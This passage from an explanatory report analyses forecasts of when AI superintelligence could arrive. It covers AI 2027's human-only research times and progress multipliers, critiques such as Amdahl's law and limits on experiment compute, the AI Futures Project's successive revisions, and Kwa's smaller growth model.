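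Their evidence for that distribution is thin. They asked eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. They also cited the large gaps in researchers' pay, but Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains how small differences in ability can produce such gaps. If a company can run only ten large experiments at a time, someone who learns from three of them may be worth far more than someone who learns from two. Hiring more people who learn from two doesn't help, because they tend to learn from the same two.

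A narrower range of ability would not by itself change the 19-year estimate, because the formula uses the time people need to take AI from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, not the size of that gap. If the gap is smaller but still takes 5 years to cross, r is lower and the estimate is the same. The estimate would fall only if the smaller gap also took less time to cross.

Under the formula, people could reach any level of ability given enough years, so ASI always arrives eventually. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to make discoveries that human civilisation never could have made, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could have. They raise this as a puzzle about how to measure the speed-up from AI, which would be infinite for such discoveries. If ASI depends on even one of them, the human-only time is infinite too.

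AI 2027's simulation assigns no probability to the possibility that people would never get from SIAR to ASI. A 20% chance of this would raise the median time for that step from 95 years to about 400, and any chance above 50% would leave no finite median.

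## What arrival dates follow, with and without AI doing the research?

Taken literally, AI 2027's estimates of how long the research would take humans alone put superintelligence around 2160. Kokotajlo and Lifland count from March 2027, and a simulation of the whole path from superhuman coder to ASI has a median of roughly 135 years. But these estimates assume a company that never gets more chips. If humans kept doing all the research while training runs kept growing, superintelligence could arrive far sooner.

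### Humans alone, with growing compute

Training compute for the biggest models grows about fivefold a year, according to the International AI Safety Report. That is 0.70 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, more than the 0.48 OOM from a threefold gain in efficiency.

The table below combines the two as an illustration, not a forecast. It uses Greenblatt's two distances from the best human researcher, 5 OOMs (roughly a superintelligent AI researcher) and 8.3 OOMs (closer to ASI). It counts time from the day a superhuman AI researcher exists, assuming nobody may use it for research. "Steady" gains mean efficiency triples every year. "Slowing" gains start at the same rate but follow the frozen-laboratory formula with β at 0.5, which suits a company whose staff and experiment budget have stopped growing.

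| Training compute | Gains in efficiency | Years for 5 OOMs | Years for 8.3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Steady | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| Fixed | Slowing | 574 | 25,700 |
| Grows fivefold a year for four years, then fixed | Steady | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Grows fivefold a year for four years, then fixed | Slowing | 21 | 1,030 |
| Grows fivefold a year throughout | Steady | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Grows fivefold a year throughout | Slowing | 5.4 | 9.6 |

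Diminishing returns lengthen the forecast from 17 years to 25,700 if compute stays fixed, but only from 7.1 years to 9.6 if compute keeps growing, because bigger training runs then provide most of the progress without new ideas. A forecaster who expects compute to keep growing can therefore be badly wrong about β and still get a reasonable date.

Compute can't grow fivefold a year for long. After 9.6 years at that rate, the largest training run would be about five million times the size of today's. The world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, so training runs can outpace it only by using a larger share of the chips or lasting longer, and both have limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the exponential growth in compute and investment will continue until 2030, so the middle rows stop that growth after four years. This adds 4.4 years to the time needed to cover the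 longer distance if efficiency gains stay steady, and a thousand years if they are slowing.

The table is also too generous because it treats compute and algorithms as separate. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so slower growth in compute would slow progress in algorithms too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* includes this dependence in its model and concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. To test the model, the paper compares training compute with time horizon in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, it finds a roughly straight line with the same slope in both.

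Suppose compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, halved from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, people would cover 8.3 OOMs in ten years. If algorithmic progress halved too, they would need 14 years.

We can turn the table into dates by assuming that a superhuman AI researcher appears on January 1, 2027. With steady gains and growing compute, people working without its help would cover the two distances sometime between 2031 and mid-2038. No such AI exists yet, so a real human-only date would be later by however long people needed to build one.

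### Why AI 2040 is not a human-only forecast

The year 2040 comes up often in this debate because of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in July 2026. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and it arrives in 2040. The deal bars the rapid progress that would come from handing AI research over to AI, so the ten-year delay looks like an estimate of how much longer humans would take to do the research.

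AI does an enormous amount of research under Plan A, so the plan doesn't show when superintelligence would arrive without AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together. In the early 2030s they raise it as fast as they think is safe. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the top human geniuses and set billions of copies to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. The ceiling, rather than a shortage of ideas, holds back superintelligence in those years.

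Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the length of the delay by weighing risks. A slower schedule gives people more time to solve alignment, but Astral Codex Ten lists several reasons not to take fifty years. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. Training also gets cheaper every year, so eventually anyone with a university's hardware could build something dangerous. These risks point to a delay of a decade or two.

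The exact year, 2040, is even less firm. According to Astral Codex Ten, the final push to superintelligence begins then "just for narrative flow", and if the AIs of that time said they needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. Of the two dates, only 2030 is an ordinary forecast, and it assumes that AI speeds up the research.

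Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the deal and predict what would follow from it. Their prediction assumes that governments set a particular ceiling, and a different ceiling would change the predicted year.

Some restrictions cause only a short delay if AI keeps doing the research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder policy than Plan A, limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, a tenth of the delay in Plan A. The company in their example devotes 64% of its compute to this work, so the cap would cut that compute by more than three quarters.

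### How much faster would AI make research?

AI 2027 gives a progress multiplier for each of its four milestones. Software progress is 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as with people alone, 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 2,000 times with ASI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the coder makes the programming part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They find the largest benefit in how a company allocates its chips. Today it divides them among several teams, because any one team would leave them idle while writing code. Giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth might make its project only 1.5 times faster. If code took no time to write, having all the chips could make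 the project about five times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this more flexible use of chips speeds up research by 1.5 to 3 times. They estimate a further gain of 1.2 to 2 times each from smaller experiments and fewer wasted runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 times from more elaborate experiments. They then take off up to a fifth because copies of one AI share its blind spots. They multiply these factors to get 5.8, which they round down to 5.

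Even 5 may be too high, because when Kokotajlo and Lifland extended the same kind of list to the SAR, they got a multiplier of 417. They rejected it as implausible and used two other methods instead.

One method estimates the answer from small surveys. Suppose everyone at the company thought and worked 30 times faster. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thinking. Six safety researchers told Kokotajlo and Lifland how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more compute. Extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute gave 22%, which would make the company about 7 times faster instead of 30. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best,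 then roughly halved it for the lack of diversity, which gave a 26-fold speedup.

The other method starts from interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, published as Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The researchers imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times faster, a 900-fold increase in mental work. Their guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times today's, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of current progress comes from bigger training runs, which the extra workers wouldn't affect. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher, and got 24.

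They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both methods use the same factor of 2.5, from their survey of eight friends. The 90% intervals are also wide, from 8 to 139 for the first method and from 5 to 112 for the second.

The same interviews give a reason to doubt the coder's multiplier. When the five researchers estimated the separate benefits one at a time, their answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times the overall figure they gave when asked for it directly. If the total from Kokotajlo and Lifland's list for the coder is too high by the same factor, the multiplier is about 2 instead of 5.

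The figures beyond the SAR are extrapolated from the survey's ratio of 3.25 between the best and the median researcher at choosing experiments. A SIAR is two such steps above the best person, and 3.25 squared is a little over 10, so the multiplier rises tenfold to 250. The same reasoning would raise it about a further 18-fold for ASI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to eightfold to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

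### From human-only years to calendar years

Human-only time can't be converted to calendar time with a single division, because the multiplier rises as the AI improves. In AI 2027, the multiplier rises exponentially between milestones.

Let H be the human-only time for a gap, m₁ the multiplier at its start, m₂ the multiplier at its end, and x the share of the work already done. Then

m(x) = m₁ × (m₂ ÷ m₁)^x

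A small piece of the work, H × dx, takes H × dx ÷ m(x) of calendar time. Adding up the pieces from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

calendar time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) ÷ ln(m₂/m₁)

For the gap from SAR to SIAR, H is 19 years and the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The bracket is 1/25 − 1/250 = 0.036, and ln 10 is 2.30, so the calendar time is 19 × 0.036 ÷ 2.30, or 0.30 years.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Average speed-up | Calendar years, by the formula | Calendar years, as published |
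|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 590 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first published figure is lower partly because it includes the 15% chance that the coder is already an SAR. The formula's three results add up to about ten months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median date for ASI at April 2028, 13 months after the coder. The totals differ because the median of a whole path can differ from the sum of the medians of its parts.

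The last gap would take the longest of any if humans did the research, at 95 years, but the shortest with AI, at two months. The uncertainty doesn't shrink in proportion. The top of AI 2027's range for this gap is a million years of human research, which would still take about 1,700 years at an average speed-up of 590. The published 80% interval for the arrival of ASI therefore runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

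(For the gap from SAR to SIAR, the forecast prints an upper limit of 56 calendar years. The formula gives about six, and the forecast's own latest date for the SIAR is 2034, so 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6.)

FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of 11.5 years for humans alone to cross that gap, and expected AI to cross it in one year. That implies an average speed-up of about 12 times, less than a fifth of the speed-up in AI 2027.

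Errors in the multipliers cause errors in the dates. If all four multipliers were half as large, each gap would take twice as long. An error in a single multiplier matters most at the start of a gap, when research is slowest. Lowering the coder's multiplier from 5 to 2 lengthens the first gap from 0.40 years to 0.73. Lowering the SAR's from 25 to 12.5 lengthens that gap only to 0.52 years, though it also lengthens the next one.

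### Does the slowest step set the pace?

A common objection to multipliers in the hundreds is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Newman's critique of AI 2027 names in its title. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. If AI makes 90% of research instantaneous and leaves the other 10% alone, research becomes only ten times faster. A multiplier of 25 therefore requires the steps that AI can't speed up to take no more than 4% of researchers' present time. For a multiplier of 2,000, those steps could take up only 14 seconds of an eight-hour day.

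Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas a better researcher makes the same discovery with fewer of them. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. By Amdahl's law, research could at most double in speed. But if AI chose experiments so well that each yielded three times as much information, a third as many would be enough, and research could more than double in speed. They also expect AI-generated training data to replace some slow work, such as collecting data from people.

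The reply is logically correct, but the size of the multiplier it supports depends on how much better than people an AI can be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better. They argue that the best researchers are far ahead of typical ones with no sign of a limit, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the best human alive. This is a good argument that AI could surpass the best human, but it can't establish that the factor is 1,000.

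Even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. AI 2027 allows about eight weeks to get from SIAR to ASI. If a typical experiment takes a week, that leaves time for eight rounds, each building on the last. People could run almost 5,000 rounds in 95 years, so the AI would have to learn as much from one round as people learn from about 600. It could run many small experiments at once and look for questions that an hour's experiment would answer, but some results may only show up in long training runs.

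A July 2026 report cited in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on doing work in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research and development. Adding millions of virtual researchers doesn't speed up research much when each step has to wait for the one before.

### Would research run out of experiments?

A second objection is that testing new algorithms takes compute, and 900 times as much mental work does not come with 900 times as many chips. The five researchers Forethought interviewed thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

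Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that their multipliers already allow for this, which is why they estimate that workers who are 30 times faster make progress only 7 times faster. They add that the surveys compared median researchers with the best ones at the same compute budget, so the gain from better judgment doesn't depend on new hardware.

Their allowance depends heavily on six people's answers. The table shows the progress of a company whose staff work 30 times faster, for different estimates of how much speed a researcher would keep with a tenth of the compute.

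| Speed kept with a tenth of the compute | Resulting speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% (lowest survey answer) | 2.8× |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted figure) | 7.7× |
| 60% (survey median) | 14× |
| 100% (highest survey answer) | 30× |

The second row gives 7.7 instead of 7 because of an arithmetic error in the forecast. Cutting compute 30-fold would leave 26% of the speed, not 22%. The error is very small compared with the range of the answers.

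Put more simply, the disagreement is about how high the multiplier can go with a fixed stock of chips. In Davidson's example of mild complements, the limit is about 30. The next table limits AI 2027's multipliers and changes nothing else.

| Highest multiplier possible | Years from coder to ASI |
|---|---|
| 2,000 (AI 2027) | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 1 (humans alone) | 118 |

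A limit of 100 delays superintelligence by less than a year, so whether the multiplier can reach 2,000 or only 100 has little effect on the date. A limit of 10 adds more than a decade, but superintelligence still arrives about a hundred years earlier than it would with people alone. The last row is also the most sensitive to the assumption of fixed hardware. If a limit of 10 stretched the wait to 12 years, the company would buy many chips in that time, and each purchase would raise the limit.

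Some critics think this process would stall before reaching ASI. Erdil and Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that after accounting for experiments and data, the returns to research (r) are probably near or below 1, or would soon fall below it. They thought AI research on fixed hardware would improve software less than tenfold before stalling. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect higher returns. They also object that GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, limits software improvement to 10,000-fold by default, while Davidson's 2023 model allows a trillionfold. If Greenblatt's estimate of 8.3 OOMs is right, GATE's 10,000-fold limit (4 OOMs) would rule out ASI on fixed hardware, whatever the multiplier.

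### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The human-only times are the weakest part of AI 2027's calculation, so models that don't need them are a useful comparison. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought tracks software efficiency instead of a series of milestones. It starts when AI can do all of a company's research, and its result depends mainly on three inputs: how much progress speeds up at that moment, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

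If efficiency has been tripling every year and full automation initially makes progress eight times faster, the first doubling takes about four weeks. If r is 1.2, Davidson's estimate in early 2025, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and ten doublings (3 OOMs) take just under six months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and ten take about four years. If r is 1.2 but automation only doubles the initial pace, ten doublings take nearly two years. The initial speedup therefore matters about as much as whether progress accelerates afterwards.

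Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from both compute and software, or roughly 1 OOM. By that measure, Greenblatt's 8.3 OOMs are about eight years of progress. The simulation therefore makes a jump from SAR to ASI within a year possible but less likely than not, whereas AI 2027's median for the same jump is well under a year.

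The simulation holds hardware fixed, so if many past gains came from scale-dependent algorithms, its returns to research are too high. Davidson (2026) accepts this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Someone who compares two methods across that whole range would attribute a lot of the gain from scaling to invention. But training compute grows only about 2.2-fold in six months, which raises the design's advantage by about 9%, so a company that compares its methods twice a year would overstate its progress only slightly. This conclusion depends on how companies measure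 progress, which they don't disclose, and Davidson asks them to publish the data.

### A model built on research taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's method with a model that simulates the research. The model's main idea is that a company with automated programmers soon has more code than its chips can run. After that, progress depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, because taste raises the value of every experiment.

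The model has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an "automated coder", able to replace a company's whole programming staff. The model originally estimated when this would happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers. In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until either it approaches the limits of intelligence or its progress fades out.

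The first stage requires estimates of how long research would take people, because people still do much of the work. The later stages depend instead on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute rises, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling in the pace of research takes less time than the last, even without new chips or better programming. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

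With the model's median settings, successive doublings in the pace of research don't come faster. By the time better taste has doubled the pace, the next doubling needs about 2.4 times as much research as the last one did, which takes 20% longer even at twice the speed. In AI 2027, the next doubling needed only about 1.4 times as much research, so it took 30% less time.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 1.6 years at AI 2027's ratio and 13 years at the new model's. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to its new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. But because the settings are uncertain, the doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

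| Time from automated coder to ASI | Model, with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's own probabilities are higher than the model's because it omits two effects. AI could help design and manufacture chips and automate the wider economy, and a company with almost unlimited labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Both effects matter more over three years than over one. Kokotajlo also shifts the model's results toward faster takeoffs, and he trusts this part of the model less than its dates for the automated coder.

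The new model gives lower odds than AI 2027 of both a very fast and a very slow path to ASI. Very slow paths are less likely because the company's compute keeps growing. In AI 2027, the company can be stuck for centuries if the feedback loop dies out on fixed hardware. In the new model, additional chips keep progress going, as growing compute did for the human researchers in the first table.

In the model, takeoff tends to be faster when the superhuman coder arrives early. This is partly because some settings make automation more powerful both before and after programming is automated, and partly because the AI Futures Project deliberately linked how fast AI improves at coding with how fast its research taste improves. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in AI 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure about the link between early arrival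 and fast takeoff, since a late coder could also bring a fast takeoff. Companies will have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods that work may use it so wastefully that AI could quickly make them much more efficient.

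## How have these forecasts held up, and which inputs move them most?

Most forecasts of superintelligence can't be scored yet, because it hasn't arrived and their dates haven't passed. But people can check whether the inputs have matched forecasters' assumptions, and whether forecasters changed their dates in response to new evidence or to correct mistakes.

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050, and Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040. Both estimated the distance to human-level AI from comparisons with the brain. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer inputs Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

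If a forecast is distance divided by rate, moving a 2023 forecast from 2040 to 2030 requires either a rate about 2.4 times as high, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or a distance 59% shorter. Researchers can measure the rate but not the distance, so the episode shows that the old rate was too low but does not test the brain-based distance.

The AI Futures Project also gives credit to older brain-based forecasts. Since 1999, Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg has given even odds of it by 2028. These dates look good now mainly because other forecasters have come to expect similar ones, so they are being judged against other forecasts rather than outcomes. Hans Moravec's first prediction, 2010, was wrong. Surveys of experts are no more reliable. In 2023, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every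 task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

### A curve that reaches infinity

AI 2027's dates came from a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. The simplest method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. After allowing for everything the models left out, Lifland gave a median of 2030, Jurkovic 2028, and three outside forecasters 2033. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's median was later by the time of publication, but the team kept the dates because moving the whole scenario would have taken a lot of work and they still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

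The simplest method extrapolated METR's time horizon, in this case the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. It was 15 minutes in March 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

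The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of this model. One objection was that the starting horizon doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. Even if AI in March 2025 could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, the date would still be December 2028. Six months later, the AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That removes the absurd result, but the forecaster then has to know which doubling time belongs to which horizon, and there was little data on that.

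The project had a better argument for the general shape of the curve. Because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the curve must bend upward at some point. METR's researchers had said the same. But the argument doesn't show when the curve bends or how sharply.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, and titotal objected that they gave no range for this figure. At 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. At 8% this takes 56 months, and at 30% it takes 15. If every doubling takes the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite. Lifland later tried to estimate the figure by comparing how hard coding projects of different lengths feel, without looking at what the answers would imply. Comparing hours with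 weeks gave 7%, and comparing weeks with years gave 30%. The project settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

Several different curves fit METR's few data points about equally well but give very different dates, so the past data could not show which curve was right. The AI Futures Project agreed with titotal about this, and admitted that it had not checked the model against earlier years before publishing.

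For a second method in the same forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and projected that AI would match the best people on it in 2026. But titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The project accepted that it had connected the parts of this method badly.

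The critique also uncovered a bug. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder existed. Halfway to that point, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the median forecast by nine months. All the fixes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median on the simplest method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

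### Five years later, mostly from corrections

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model moved the date again. With Lifland's median settings and the upward-bending curve, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031, a shift of about five years. With constant doubling times, the old model gave September 2028, so the shift was 3.25 years.

| Change | Years later | Kind of change |
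|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate coding | 2 | Corrected modelling |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to research | 1 | Corrected modelling |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 | New projection |
| New settings, mostly for time horizons | 1 | Partly new evidence |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from a measurement, which was that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

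The most important mistake, in the first row, was failing to allow for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software progress and kept helping by the same amount, efficiency gains rose permanently from threefold to ninefold a year. In the growth model described earlier, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If β, which sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5 and the human inputs keep growing as before, the growth rate falls back toward threefold a year. Efficiency ends up four times what it would have been without AI, a head start of about 1.3 years that never gets longer.

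The project said it hadn't realised it was making this assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland's companion forecast of the path from coder to ASI included diminishing returns, so the mistake affected the starting date but not the human-only times. Someone who extends a straight trend line for a company with frozen resources makes the same mistake.

Lifland also moved the new model's forecast for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for possible data shortages and undiscovered errors. A similar adjustment had worked well in April 2025, when Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was later than the model's.

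### Earlier again in 2026

The next revision moved the forecasts earlier, this time mostly because of new evidence. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised tests and measurements of new models showed the time horizon doubling faster than either had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5.

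Some of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast was still a judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this accounts for about six months of a total shift of about a year and a half.

By August the AI Futures Project preferred a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If programmers were only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the growth would start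 from 0.04 and the date would be spring 2030.

This method, a revenue trend and METR's time horizons all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the settings before seeing the answers, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. The project acknowledged, however, that its forecasters might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views.

In the August update, the model also stopped treating the present rate of progress as the rate people would achieve alone, an assumption that matters for any human-only forecast. Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.5 OOMs, of which people alone would have managed 1.2. A forecaster who divides three doublings by 1.2 concludes that each OOM yields 2.5 doublings, when it yields two. Applying 2.5 to the full 1.5 OOMs gives 3.75 doublings a year, which is 25% too fast.

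The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

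| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | Corrected modelling |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's | Small changes |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment |

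In August, the table switches from dates for the automated coder to dates for the SAR, a more advanced milestone, so Kokotajlo's later date that month doesn't mean his forecast had slipped.

The November revision depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up from AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace is 1.3 to 3 times what it was earlier. Combined with METR's guess about AI's share, that range puts the speed-up from AI between 1.2 and 2.1. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median date for the SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date was later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

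This filtering keeps the rare simulations that happened to be right about November, but their settings may still be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no strong conclusion. In December 2025 they had decided that their old model overstated how much AI would help before it could automate coding, but if METR is right, their correction went too far.

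Other people changed their forecasts at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. These forecasters were reacting to the same assessment, so their agreement provides little further evidence for it.

### Events compared with the scenario

AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecast and found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% with later data, and in August the project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

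Individual results vary widely around the average. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Whether the time horizon prediction succeeded depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had shown the public, which contained an error.

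The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's contribution to research was only 17% of the predicted level. The objection is serious because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the same measure was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown that quickly, but such a large change in the estimate within a year also shows that no one can measure it well.

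### A model with eight settings

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 settings. In February 2026 Kwa published a model with eight for METR, after about 15 hours of work. It uses the growth equation with one addition:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. When AI does half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, so their labour counts double, and when AI does 99%, it counts a hundredfold. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 1.

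In Kwa's model, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035. Kwa left out any special advantage from superhuman research taste and assumed that AI never takes over the last few tasks, so the model leans toward later dates. It doesn't estimate the distance to ASI, and Kwa thought it probably couldn't be tested against past data, because AI did so little research before 2025.

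Kwa wrote the smaller model partly because changing the setting that AI 2027 fixed at 10% can move the larger model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in December 2025. Keeping doubling times constant moved the date five years later, to 2034, while setting them at a constant four months or so gave 2030.

Kwa's model is most sensitive to β and to how much efficiency has to improve for AI to take over more tasks. Even so, a β of 0.9 only delays 99% automation to 2034. Unlike research by people with fixed resources, research in the model gets more compute and more AI labour over time, so it can speed up even as ideas get harder to find.

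### Which inputs matter most to a human-only forecast

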